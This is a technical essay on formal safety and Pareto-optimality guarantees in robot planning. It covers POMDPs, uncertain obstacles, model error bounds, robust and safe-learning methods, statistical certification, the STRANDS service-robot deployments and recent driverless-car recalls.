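Even small errors weaken a Pareto-optimality guarantee. Suppose every score on the grid is within *e* of its physical value. If no policy dominates the robot's policy on the grid, then no policy is physically better by more than 2*e* on every measure at once. But another policy might be just as fast and far safer. If two routes actually take 8 minutes each, but the grid scores are 7.9 for the dangerous one and 8.1 for the safe one, both are undominated on the grid. A planner that returns a single policy may then choose the dangerous one.

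### When the robot can't observe its state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot receives the observation but not the state. It can keep a belief, a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose somebody is standing in a doorway 5% of the time, and the camera misses a person in one frame out of ten but never reports one who isn't there. After one clear frame, the probability that somebody is there is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. A second clear frame lowers it to about 0.05% if the misses are independent. If the camera always misses the same people, such as those in dark clothes, the second frame leaves the probability at about 0.5%.

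The belief contains everything in the history that matters for planning, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. But even two physical states give infinitely many beliefs. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard even over a limited number of steps. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that without such a limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. It follows that no algorithm can always find the exact Pareto front for that probability and some other measure, because one end of the front gives the highest probability, which would answer the question.

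Approximate guarantees are still possible with discounting. If no reward is larger than 10 and γ is 0.9, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.003 to the value, so a planner can ignore it. The same cutoff doesn't work for the probability of ever hitting someone, because late collisions count in full.

The bound in Safe Explicable Planning doesn't carry over directly either. Suppose the cart's camera shows a clear doorway. Going through is worth 10 if the doorway really is clear and −10 if somebody is there, and waiting is worth 9 in both cases. At δ = 0.95, the bound requires at least 9.5 if the doorway is clear, so the cart must go, and at least 8.55 if somebody is there, so it must wait. The cart can't tell the two cases apart, so no policy meets the bound in both. A designer could apply the bound to beliefs instead, but it would then no longer protect a person the camera missed.

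### Shadows around uncertain obstacles

Planners can avoid the general problem by bounding the risk of one path at a time. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) does this with ε-shadows. An obstacle's ε-shadow is a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε, so a path that stays out of the shadow hits the obstacle with probability at most ε.

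The region must contain the whole obstacle because limiting the chance that each point is occupied does not by itself limit the chance that a path hits the obstacle. In the aisle with the pallet, every point has at most a 10% chance of being occupied, but a path through all ten bays always hits the pallet. A region that contains the whole pallet with 90% probability must include nine of the ten bays, so a path that avoids the region can enter only one bay.

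If the robot estimates that a flat wall is 5 metres away, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the 1% shadow begins at about 4.88 metres. To allow for errors in a wall's angle as well, Axelrod and colleagues describe each face of an obstacle by a list of numbers α with a joint normal distribution. They draw an ellipsoid around the estimated α so that it contains the true α with probability 1 − ε. The shadow is every point that would be behind the face for at least one α in the ellipsoid.

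To check a path, the algorithm enlarges each obstacle's shadow until it touches the path. The ε at that point bounds the risk from that obstacle, and the sum over all obstacles bounds the total risk, even if the errors are dependent. Distant obstacles add almost nothing to the sum, so clutter elsewhere in the building barely loosens the bound. In one test, the algorithm certified a risk of 0.0022% with six collision checks per obstacle. Estimating that risk by simulation would take about 450,000 runs to see ten collisions.

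Poor data can make a shadow useless. As ε shrinks, the ellipsoid grows, and eventually it contains α = 0. The face could then point in any direction, and the shadow fills all of space. If the estimate is three standard deviations from zero, no method can produce a useful shadow for ε below about 0.13%. In two dimensions, the ellipsoid method fails below about 2.9%. When the shadow fills all of space, the robot can't certify any path at that ε, however cautious, until it gets better observations.

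A robot that replans as it moves can exceed its risk limit even if every plan stays within it. In an example from the paper, the limit is 30% and the first plan carries risks of 20%, 5% and 5% from three obstacles. After passing the first obstacle, the robot switches to a plan with risks of 20% and 10% from the other two. Each plan's risks total 30%, but the chance of a collision over the whole run is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. (The paper gives more than 65%, which would fit three successive risks of 30%.) Axelrod and colleagues prevent this by counting the risk already taken, which leaves 10% for the rest of the run.

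The same thing can happen with δ. If the cart with two blind corners on its route slows at the first and then replans, slowing at the second looks better to the person watching. The cart then slows at both corners, which breaks the bound at δ = 0.85 even though each plan met it.

Axelrod and colleagues also build an RRT that adds a node only if the path to it meets the risk limit, so every path it returns meets the limit too. They doubt that it always finds such a path when one exists, because it can reach a place by a route that has already used up the allowed risk. Keeping several undominated routes to each place would help. But the risk from an obstacle depends on the path's riskiest point with respect to that obstacle, so each node would need a separate cost for every obstacle, and the sets of routes could become enormous.

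### Stopping within the space already seen

A shadow requires an estimate of the obstacle, and a robot has no estimate of obstacles hidden behind a corner. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) calls a policy safe only if it avoids collisions in every world consistent with what the robot has seen. One such world has solid obstacles everywhere the robot hasn't looked. A safe policy must therefore keep the robot out of inevitable collision states, from which it would hit something in that world whatever it did next.

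For a vehicle going straight ahead, this sets a speed limit. Stopping from speed *v* with braking *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*). One of the simulated vehicles in the paper brakes at 1 m/s² and has a top speed of 9 m/s, so it needs 40.5 metres to stop from full speed. With 8 metres of free space in view, it must not exceed 4 m/s, and with 2 metres in view before a blind corner, the limit is 2 m/s.

Janson and colleagues prove that no safe policy can achieve a lower cost than the best path that keeps the robot out of states where it can't be sure of avoiding a crash. Whether a state qualifies depends on what the robot would have seen by that point. A policy can reach this lowest cost if it plans with a guess about the unseen part of the map and the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the robot loses time but doesn't crash, because it never relies on the guess for stopping. A designer can therefore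 use an old map or a learned prediction for speed without weakening the safety guarantee.

Checking every possible manoeuvre would take too long, so the planner tries only three: braking straight ahead, to the left and to the right. It accepts a state if at least one of them ends within observed free space without hitting anything on the way. This test may reject some safe states but never accepts an unsafe one. The implementation checks only the state at the end of each action. That is enough if the action itself stays within observed free space, since the robot can always finish it and then stop.

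The proof assumes that nothing in the world moves, that the sensors make no errors and that the robot's estimate of its own state is exact. People violate the first assumption because they can walk into space that was empty when the robot scanned it. The vehicle takes four seconds to stop from 4 m/s, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 metres in that time. To guarantee that the vehicle could stop before anyone stepped into its way, its sensors would also have to confirm that nobody was within 6 metres of its braking path.

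## When the transition probabilities are wrong or unknown

A planner calculates returns and collision probabilities from its model's transition probabilities, which designers can usually only estimate. At the sticking door, the chance that a push works was 0.8 in the cart's model. If the true chance was 0.4, pushing was the worse plan. A proof about the model can still support a weaker claim about the world if the designer can bound the model's error.

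### How far a value can move

A policy can have different values in the model and in the world when the rewards are the same but the transition probabilities differ. The usual measure of how much these probabilities differ is total variation distance. For a given state and action, it is the largest difference between the model's and the world's probabilities for any event at the next step. If a push works with probability 0.8 in the model and 0.79 in the world, the distance for that action is 0.01. Let ε be the largest distance over all states and actions.

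Let *D* be the largest gap between the policy's two values in any state. The gap has two causes. The next state has different probabilities, which changes its expected value by at most ε times the range of possible values. The next state's own value can also differ, by at most *D*. Both effects come one step later, so the discount factor applies to both:

*D* ≤ γ × (ε × range + *D*), which gives *D* ≤ γ × ε × range / (1 − γ)

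With γ = 0.95, values between 0 and 10, and an error of 0.01, *D* is at most 0.95 × 0.01 × 10 / 0.05 = 1.9. A policy with a certified value of 8.5 may therefore have a true value of only 6.6. If the best policy's true value is still 10, a robot that was supposed to achieve 85% of the best value may achieve only 66%.

This bound is a little too pessimistic. Imagine running the model and the world side by side and giving them the same random outcomes whenever possible. At each step they part with probability at most ε, and once they have parted they can't part again. Counting only the first parting gives

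*D* ≤ γ × ε × range / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 1.6 in the example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a study of planning with inaccurate models, uses this tighter form, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 to be the best possible in general.

Requiring a higher value in the model can't make up for the error here. To be sure of 8.5 in the world, the robot would need a policy worth 8.5 + 1.6 = 10.1 in the model, and no policy is worth more than 10. Only a more accurate model would help, and that takes a lot of data. Estimating a success probability near 0.8 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,100 pushes at the door, and the robot would have to repeat this for every other action with an uncertain outcome.

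The side-by-side argument also covers undiscounted collision probabilities over a whole run. If the error is 0.001 per step and the run lasts 100 steps, the modelled and real runs diverge with probability at most 100 × 0.001, so the true collision probability can be up to 10 percentage points higher than the certified one. Suppose the slow route takes 100 steps and has a certified collision probability of zero, but the model omits a 0.1% chance at each step that somebody steps in front of the cart. The true collision probability is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, almost as high as on the fast route.

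Most errors reduce the value by less than the general bound allows. In the door example, where γ is 0.9, lowering the success probability from 0.8 to 0.79 reduces the value of pushing from 9.756 to 9.741, while the bound allows a drop of nearly 1. The actual drop is small because a failed push causes only a short delay, which the bound doesn't take into account.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

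A planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value in the model. That estimate can be high either because the policy is good or because the model is wrong about it, so it tends to be too high. If the policy were chosen without using the model, the estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose ten policies each have a true value of 8, and the model's estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy that looks best will have an estimated value of about 8.8 on average. With a thousand policies, this average rises to about 9.6, but the chosen policy is still worth 8.

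Safety checks have the same problem. If the floor is 8.5, all ten policies are unsafe, but each has a 16% chance of passing, and there is an 82% chance that at least one does. In a real MDP the effect is usually smaller, because policies share many transitions and therefore share errors.

Safe Explicable Planning maximises value in the human's model and uses the robot's model only to check safety, so errors in the robot's transition probabilities affect only that check. But the search accepts a lower return to match people's expectations, so it tends to choose a policy close to the safety bound, where a small error is enough to make the policy unsafe.

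### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines this problem. Two transition models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if one policy in the set is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. At the door, pushing is better than going round if it works more than about 47% of the time. Models with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 are therefore exploitable, but models with 0.8 and 0.5 are not.

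The paper's main theorem is that this kind of agreement is rare when policies can vary continuously. If the set of policies contains a region in which every action probability can move slightly in any direction, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the two rankings must then be identical. This last step is the hard one and relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

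Restricting the robot to sensible policies doesn't help, because the theorem holds for the full set of memoryless randomised policies, for the subset whose value is within a small distance of the best, and for the subset that almost always take the same action in each state.

"Exploitable" sounds more alarming than the definition justifies, since the reversal may be tiny and may not involve the policy the planner chooses. Suppose carts start equally often at either of two doors. In the model, pushing instead of going round gains 0.7 at the first door and 0.5 at the second, and in the world the two gains are swapped. Pushing only at the first door then beats pushing only at the second in the model but loses to it in the world. Pushing at both doors is best in both the model and the world, so the planner makes no mistake. But if the designer also limits wear on the hinges, and the limit allows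 pushing at only one door, the planner picks the wrong one. So reversals probably matter more for planners with bounds and trade-offs than for planners that can take every available gain.

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets, such as the deterministic policies that Hanni and colleagues compare. But the paper gives a counterexample showing that for some finite sets, too, any two models that disagree about the ranking put some pair in opposite orders. It leaves open which finite sets avoid this.

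A designer who tolerates small reversals can still rule out larger ones. A reversal then counts only if each model prefers its own favourite policy by more than a set tolerance. For that to happen, the model must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than the tolerance, which is impossible if the side-by-side bound is at or below it. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this condition holds for an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of up to 11 steps, or a discount factor of up to about 0.91. Planning with γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps, would require reducing the error to about 0.0028.

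A robot with a poor model can rank its policies more reliably by looking less far ahead. But part of the improvement comes from giving even less weight to late collisions.

### Planning for every model in a range

Instead of one probability for each transition, a designer can give the planner a range. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, look for policies that meet several targets at once whatever the true probabilities are, provided they lie within the stated intervals. They treat the choice of probabilities as an opponent's move and call the opponent "nature". With one objective, the planner repeatedly updates each state's value using

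value = max over actions of (reward + min over permitted probabilities of the expected next value)

The inner step is easy to compute. It gives the worst next states as much probability as their intervals allow.

Suppose the cart has pushed at the door 100 times and succeeded 80 times. A 95% confidence interval for the success probability is about 0.71 to 0.87. In the worst case, pushing is worth about 9.61, which is more than the detour's 9. If the cart has pushed only ten times and succeeded eight times, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.97, the worst case is below 9, and the robust planner takes the detour. If the true probability is 0.8, the cart then loses about 0.76 of value per run by not pushing.

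The guarantee requires every interval to contain the true probability. With a thousand uncertain actions and a separate 95% interval for each, about 50 intervals will miss the true value, so the designer has to widen them all. The opponent can also pick the worst probability for every door at once, and a different one on each visit. If a single cause such as damp weather makes doors stick, some of these combinations may never occur, but the robot still gives up performance to guard against them.

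Planning for the worst case changes the Pareto front. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, one action reaches a target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and earns a reward of 3. Another reaches it with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5 and earns 1. Both intervals are centered on 1/2, so a planner that used midpoints would discard the second action as dominated. A robust planner keeps the second action because it guarantees a probability of at least 2/5, while the first guarantees only 1/3. Choosing between the two actions at random, with varying odds, gives all the guarantees in between.

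For larger problems, the algorithm finds the front by maximising the worst case of a weighted sum and repeating this with different weights. Hahn and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard and state that their algorithm always gives correct answers. However, the algorithm as printed has a gap, because it scores all the objectives under the one choice of probabilities that minimises the weighted sum, while the definition of a guarantee allows a separate worst case for each objective.

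Suppose the robot's only action leads to room A or room B, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot can guarantee only 0.4 for each room. If room A has the larger weight, the weighted sum is lowest when A has probability 0.4 and B has 0.6, so the algorithm records (0.4, 0.6) as guaranteed. A designer can avoid this error by computing the finished policy's worst case for each objective separately.

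The paper's robot example has a 204-state model with four actions per state, in which a robot with noisy motion has to reach a target without hitting obstacles and without travelling far. Hahn and colleagues computed the front and then picked three points from it:

| Minimum chance of reaching the target | Maximum expected distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | Takes a long route through open space |
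| 90% | 45 | Chooses at random between caution and risk |
| 66% | 25 | Heads for a narrow passage |

In 500 simulations of each policy, the results were consistent with the targets. The middle policy also chooses at random between cautious and risky behaviour, and a mix of roughly five cautious runs to one risky run would produce similar figures. The gap in the algorithm could matter here because a robot that crashes early also stops travelling, so the probabilities that are worst for reaching the target are not the worst for distance.

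The intervals in this example come from uncertainty about where the robot is within each grid cell, but the amount of noise in its motion is an assumption. If the floor is more slippery than the designers expected, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Learning the probabilities within the limits

A robot can also learn the probabilities by acting, but then it has to try policies before it knows whether they are safe. Li and colleagues prove that a robot with several objectives can learn with "zero constraint violation" and approach a policy that is Pareto-optimal among the safe ones. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps in each run, and the existence of a policy that stays strictly within every limit (strict feasibility). For the main result, the robot must also know such a policy and its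 expected costs before it starts.

In each round, the algorithm estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from earlier runs, with a margin of error for each. It computes a new candidate policy using the high end of the reward estimates, so that the robot tries unfamiliar actions. It then calculates the highest cost the candidate could have, given the data. If that exceeds the limit, the robot makes a weighted random choice between the candidate and the known safe policy at the start of the run.

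Suppose the limit on the collision probability is 5%, the known safe policy has a 1% chance of a collision, and the candidate's could be as high as 9%. The robot uses the safe policy with probability

(9 − 5) / (9 − 1) = 0.5

and the overall collision probability is then at most 5%. "Zero violation" therefore means that the average, including the coin toss, never exceeds the limit. On half of these runs the cart may follow a policy that breaks it. In the first round the robot has no data, so the candidate simply picks actions at random and the algorithm assumes that it always collides. The robot still uses it on about 4% of occasions, because 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1% is about 5%.

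This caution slows learning. Part of the proved bound on how far the final policy falls short is proportional to one over the square of the safe policy's margin. In the example the margin is 4 percentage points, so the factor is 1/0.04² = 625. Halving the margin would quadruple that part of the bound. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the robot would need 16 times as many runs to make up the difference.

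If the robot knows a safe policy but not its costs, it first has to run that policy repeatedly to estimate them. For a million runs in total and 95% confidence, this stage can take up to about 90,000 runs under the proof. If the robot knows no safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error, and it may break the limits while doing so. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant, which means only that it doesn't keep growing as the robot learns. Even for 20 states, four actions, ten steps and the same margin, their formula gives a search of about ten billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. A real robot might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

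The Pareto guarantee is also approximate. The algorithm scores a policy by how far each objective falls short of its best value among safe policies, and it penalizes the largest weighted shortfall most, much like the weighted maximum of Wilde and colleagues. If all weights are positive, a policy with the best score is Pareto-optimal among the safe policies. But after any finite number of runs, the robot's policy has a score that is only close to the best, so another safe policy may still dominate it by a small amount.

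*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous motion with a single objective. Its method lets the robot switch to its safe policy partway through a run. Before each action, the robot adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it takes the action if the estimate is 5 but switches at once if the estimate is 7. The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every round of learning.

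The safe policy must be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, including those reached by exploration. A rule such as "brake gently" might meet this requirement on a dry floor but fail on a wet ramp. The designer must also know how abruptly the robot's motion can change between neighbouring states. Data alone can't confirm this, because an icy patch could lie between two places where the robot has measured its grip.

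The proof also assumes that the model's margins of error contain the true motion. In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data and use their disagreement as the margin. In their tests, a small race car ended with about twice the reward of its safe policy while staying within the cost limit. But if all the networks fail to predict the same hazard, their predictions agree and the margin is too small.

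### Testing the finished policy

A designer can instead train a policy by any method and then test it. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) draws random scenarios from a simulator, each with a starting state and a series of disturbances, and checks whether the policy stays safe and earns at least a stated return. If the policy fails, the program adds the failed scenarios to its training set, improves the policy and tests it again. If the policy passes, the program certifies with 99% confidence that it would fail on at most 1% of scenarios.

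In a single test, a policy that fails on more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 1% chance of completing 459 independent scenarios without a failure, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The program used more than a thousand scenarios. This calculation doesn't require transition probabilities, and it applies whether the policy is a short list of rules or a large neural network.

Repeated testing weakens the certificate for the same reason that searching through many policies does. If the program tests ten bad policies in turn, and each has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. The printed proof covers only the final test. A designer can fix this by making each test stricter than the last, so that the chances of a mistake across all the tests add up to no more than 1%.

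Curcio and colleagues applied the safety test to 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed. Their own policies passed. On the hardest task, a humanoid, their certified minimum return was 12,240, higher than the best average return among the comparison policies, 11,888. On a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505 and the best average was 10,133. A minimum is naturally lower than an average, so the second comparison overstates the performance lost to certification. The method clearly takes more computing, about 10,900 processor-hours for the humanoid, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card for standard methods.

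The paper also states that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", which goes beyond the certificate. A humanoid that fell in one scenario out of 5,000 would still have about an 82% chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without falling. To certify a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the program would need about 4.6 million consecutive scenarios without a failure. The certificate also does not cover Pareto optimality, because the test shows only that a policy is good enough and gives no information about policies the search never tried.

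This method replaces known transition probabilities with a simulator, and the error bound applies to simulators too. If the simulator is wrong by 0.001 per step and a run lasts 100 steps, a policy with a certified failure rate of 1% could fail on as many as 10.5% of real runs. Adding noise during training and testing helps if the real disturbances resemble the noise. With small random errors in the sensors and motors, the certified minimum fell by 10% for the humanoid and 27% for a two-legged walker. But the certified minimum rose slightly in some tasks with a speed limit, so part of these differences is probably due to chance in training. Curcio and colleagues leave the question of how well their policies transfer to physical robots to future work.

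## What is recorded of robots in use

Few planners with formal guarantees seem to have run for long outside a laboratory. The best-documented ones come from STRANDS, a European research project that put wheeled service robots in offices and a care home. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues reported in *The STRANDS Project* (2016) that the robots worked for a total of 104 days and covered 116 km in four deployments in 2014 and 2015.

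### A guarantee in daily use

In *Now or later?* (2015), Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues drew a network over each building's floor plan, with nodes at places such as desks and doorways, and modelled movement along it as an MDP. Each time a robot tried to travel between two nodes, it logged whether it got through and how long it took. A program fitted repeating cycles to these logs, so a doorway could have one success probability at noon and another in the evening. They found that these cycles predicted outcomes in long-term data from two offices better than a static model did.

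A robot that learns while in use corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If it overestimates its chance of success in a corridor, it keeps using the corridor, fails, and lowers the estimate. If it underestimates that chance, it avoids the corridor and collects no data that could raise the estimate.

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, describe what the planner guarantees in its model. It ranks three measures strictly:

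1. the probability of completing the whole task, which should be as high as possible
2. progress through the task, so that a robot that finds one office locked still checks the others
3. the expected time until no further progress is possible

A policy that is best in this order is also Pareto-optimal on the three measures, because any policy at least as good on all three would have to tie with it on the first, then on the second, and then on the third. But the ranking gives only one point on the Pareto front.

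In a simulated example, a robot has to visit three rooms without entering a spot where it would block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, and the direct route to some of the rooms ends at the forbidden spot one time in five. The planner sends the robot on a detour, so only closed doors can stop it, and it completes the task with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 when the robot succeeds and 14.58 when it fails, because closed doors leave it with less to do. Lacerda and colleagues point out that a planner that minimised time alone might therefore try to make the task impossible as quickly as it could.

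The printed algorithm has a flaw in its third measure. It starts the expected time of every unfinished state at infinity and then averages over the possible next states. If a failed attempt can leave the robot where it was, as at the sticking door, the average stays infinite, so the planner never gets a finite time to compare. The software on the robots may well handle this differently.

The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, England, with more than 2,000 square metres, 94 nodes and four doors that somebody had to hold open. The robot carried objects between people there. Building the model, solving it and preparing the policy took less than seven seconds, fast enough to plan each delivery as it came up. Some deployments lasted up to four months.

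What the guarantee covers in this task depends on the definition of completion. The robot completes the task if the receiver takes the object, if the sender takes it back, or if the sender never hands anything over. It must then drive to a waiting place. Suppose the robot always gets where it is going, the sender is present 90% of the time, the receiver 80%, and the sender is still there for a return 70% of the time. The probability of completion is then

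0.1 + 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 94.6%

but the object reaches the receiver on only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs. A user who read "94.6%" as the chance of a delivery would be badly misled, although the calculation is right.

Lacerda and colleagues don't report how often the robots completed their tasks in practice, so nobody can compare the computed probabilities with observed ones. Hawes and colleagues measured how long the robots ran without expert help and what share of the permitted time they spent on tasks (a little over half in 2015), but neither measurement tests the guarantee.

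### What stopped the robots

The logs do show how often the world departed from the plan. In the two deployments of 2015, the robots covered about 68 km and made 2,288 attempts to recover from a navigation failure, or one every 30 metres. Hawes and colleagues count a recovery as successful if no other failure follows within a minute or a metre:

| Problem | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| No valid path | 1,700 | 707 |
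| Bumper pressed | 325 | 177 |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 |

A single incident could take many attempts, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that most incidents ended badly. Many ended with a person's help. When something pressed the bumper, a hardware switch that worked independently of the MDP cut the drive, and the robot asked passers-by to push it clear.

Seven continuous runs ended in 2015. One ended when a decorator switched off the robot, two because of bugs in the project's own software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. The guarantee did not cover these failures, because it assumes that the robot can execute the actions its policy selects, and an MDP of routes and doors has no state for unresponsive motors or a robot that has been switched off.

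The results were harmless because a service robot that stops in a corridor usually only blocks the way. The same failures would matter more in a robot that has to keep moving to stay safe.

### A front computed for a care home

The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) cites STRANDS as an example of multi-objective model checking inside a robot's control software. The published guarantee is a strict ranking, but some of the same researchers also computed a Pareto front. In *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017), a care-home robot delivers water to staff before a deadline and chats with residents and staff if it has time. The two objectives are the probability of finishing the deliveries on time and a reward for the conversations.

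Deadlines make the model much larger, because the best action depends on the time left. With a 20-minute deadline, one version has 10.5 million states. The researchers first solved a smaller problem with no clock, trading expected delivery time against conversations. They kept only the actions that appeared in some policy on the resulting Pareto front, then added the clock. This removed more than 95% of the states.

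The shortcut weakens the guarantee on reward, but the reported on-time probabilities are still exact for the model. With that probability held at about 99%, the policies earned between 73% and 99.6% of the best possible reward. In the worst case, another policy had the same on-time probability and earned over a third more reward, so the planner's policy was dominated.

For the care-home study, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes wrote the probabilities by hand, for example an 80% chance that a short trip takes 15 seconds and a 20% chance that it takes 90 seconds in a crowd. They computed the policies and a Pareto front but didn't run the policies on a robot. The deployed robots used learned probabilities and a ranking instead of a Pareto front.

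*Probabilistic Model Checking* mentions a trial at sea in which policies for underwater robots collecting data from sensors did better than hand-designed ones. This is some evidence that the planner is useful, but doesn't show that its predicted probabilities were accurate.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) estimate the probabilities from the operating data of underwater vehicles and check the safety requirements both before and during a mission. One of their estimators uses a set of prior beliefs instead of a single one. Suppose a valve has opened on all of 20 attempts, and each prior counts as two imaginary attempts. The estimated failure rate is 0/22 if both imaginary attempts succeeded and 2/22, or about 9%, if both failed. A cautious planner uses the 9%, and the range between the two estimates narrows as real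 data come in.

### How many trials a claim needs

Researchers could compare a computed probability of success with a robot's actual success rate by running repeated trials. Suppose the three-room planner computes a 72.9% chance of success and a robot completes 60 of 100 runs. With 95% confidence, the robot's true success rate is then at most about 68%, so the model's estimate was too high. Detecting a smaller gap takes more runs, about 500 for a four-in-five chance of detecting a shortfall of five percentage points.

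*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives bounds of this kind for any policy, including a neural network. A rollout is one complete run, in a simulator or on a physical robot. The bounds depend only on the number of rollouts, their results and the error rate the user accepts, however complicated the robot is.

For a simple record of successes and failures, their bound is analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from statistics. It asks how high the true failure rate could be before a record this good became too unlikely. With no failures, this is the calculation behind the certificates of Curcio and colleagues. At 95% confidence, the numbers of trials are:

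| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At ten minutes a run, 2,995 trials take about three weeks of continuous running. The four STRANDS deployments completed a total of 8,444 tasks. Even if those tasks had been identical trials with no injuries, they would only have shown that injuries happen on fewer than about one task in 2,800.

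The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because a test of that length allows one failure. A policy that fails 1% of the time then passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing the best of several policies also requires a correction, as do the repeated tests of Curcio and colleagues. Dividing the permitted error equally among ten policies raises the number of trials for each from 299 to 528.

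Vincent and colleagues also bound a measure of how badly a run goes, such as its duration. A user may want the value at risk, which is the duration that only a stated share of runs exceeds, or the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share. If 95 of 100 deliveries take four minutes and the others take 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the 95% value at risk is four minutes, while the average over the worst 5% is 40. The value at risk does not reflect how long the bad runs last, but it is easier to bound. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs will take longer than the longest of 59 test runs. To bound the average of the worst runs, the user also needs an upper limit on how long a run can take.

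These confidence bounds hold only if the test conditions match the conditions of use exactly and the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a robot fails on 1% of runs in the building but only 0.5% in the test hall, where the floor is clean. It then has a 22% chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure, so the confidence is 78% rather than the stated 95%. Vincent and colleagues derive how far confidence falls for a given shift in conditions and how to widen the bounds to allow for it, but someone must still estimate how large a shift to expect.

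Trials on the physical robot remove the gap between simulator and world, but the world can still change afterwards, and a robot that learns changes too. The STRANDS robots updated their probabilities as they worked, so their policy could change over a month, and a month of runs was not a sample from a single policy.

The published tests of the method simulated walkers, a swimmer and a hand holding an egg. They confirm the statistics but do not show how well simulators match real sites.

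### Crashes and recalls

Driverless cars have a longer public record than robots whose planners have proven guarantees, because the cars' makers must report crashes and defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). None of the companies below appears to have claimed a Pareto-optimality theorem for its cars, so their crashes do not refute one, but they show how the premises of such theorems can fail on the road.

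In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. The injuries were minor. Janson and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because they assume that nothing in the world moves. The car could stop for anything it had seen, but not for somebody stepping out of a space it couldn't see. A lower speed limit past parked vehicles would reduce the harm but make trips longer, and somebody has to judge how much delay is acceptable.

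A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars because they could drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. A school bus is easy to see and the law is clear, so the fault seems to lie in the rule the software applied. For a planner with a safety bound, this means the constraint was wrong, and a proof that the cars met it would not have protected children crossing the road.

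Two recalls from May 2025 concern sensing and prediction. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers, after a series of low-speed collisions without injuries. Thin barriers are easy to misjudge, and a planner that treats one as open road violates the assumption that it knows its state. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. The car had approached from the side and stopped, but the robotaxi's software had predicted that it would keep moving. This was an error in the transition model, and a robust planner guards against such an error only if the possibilities it allows include the other car stopping at the kerb.

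In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after most collisions, so the rule would have looked good in most tests, but it was disastrous here because the car had misidentified the collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November.

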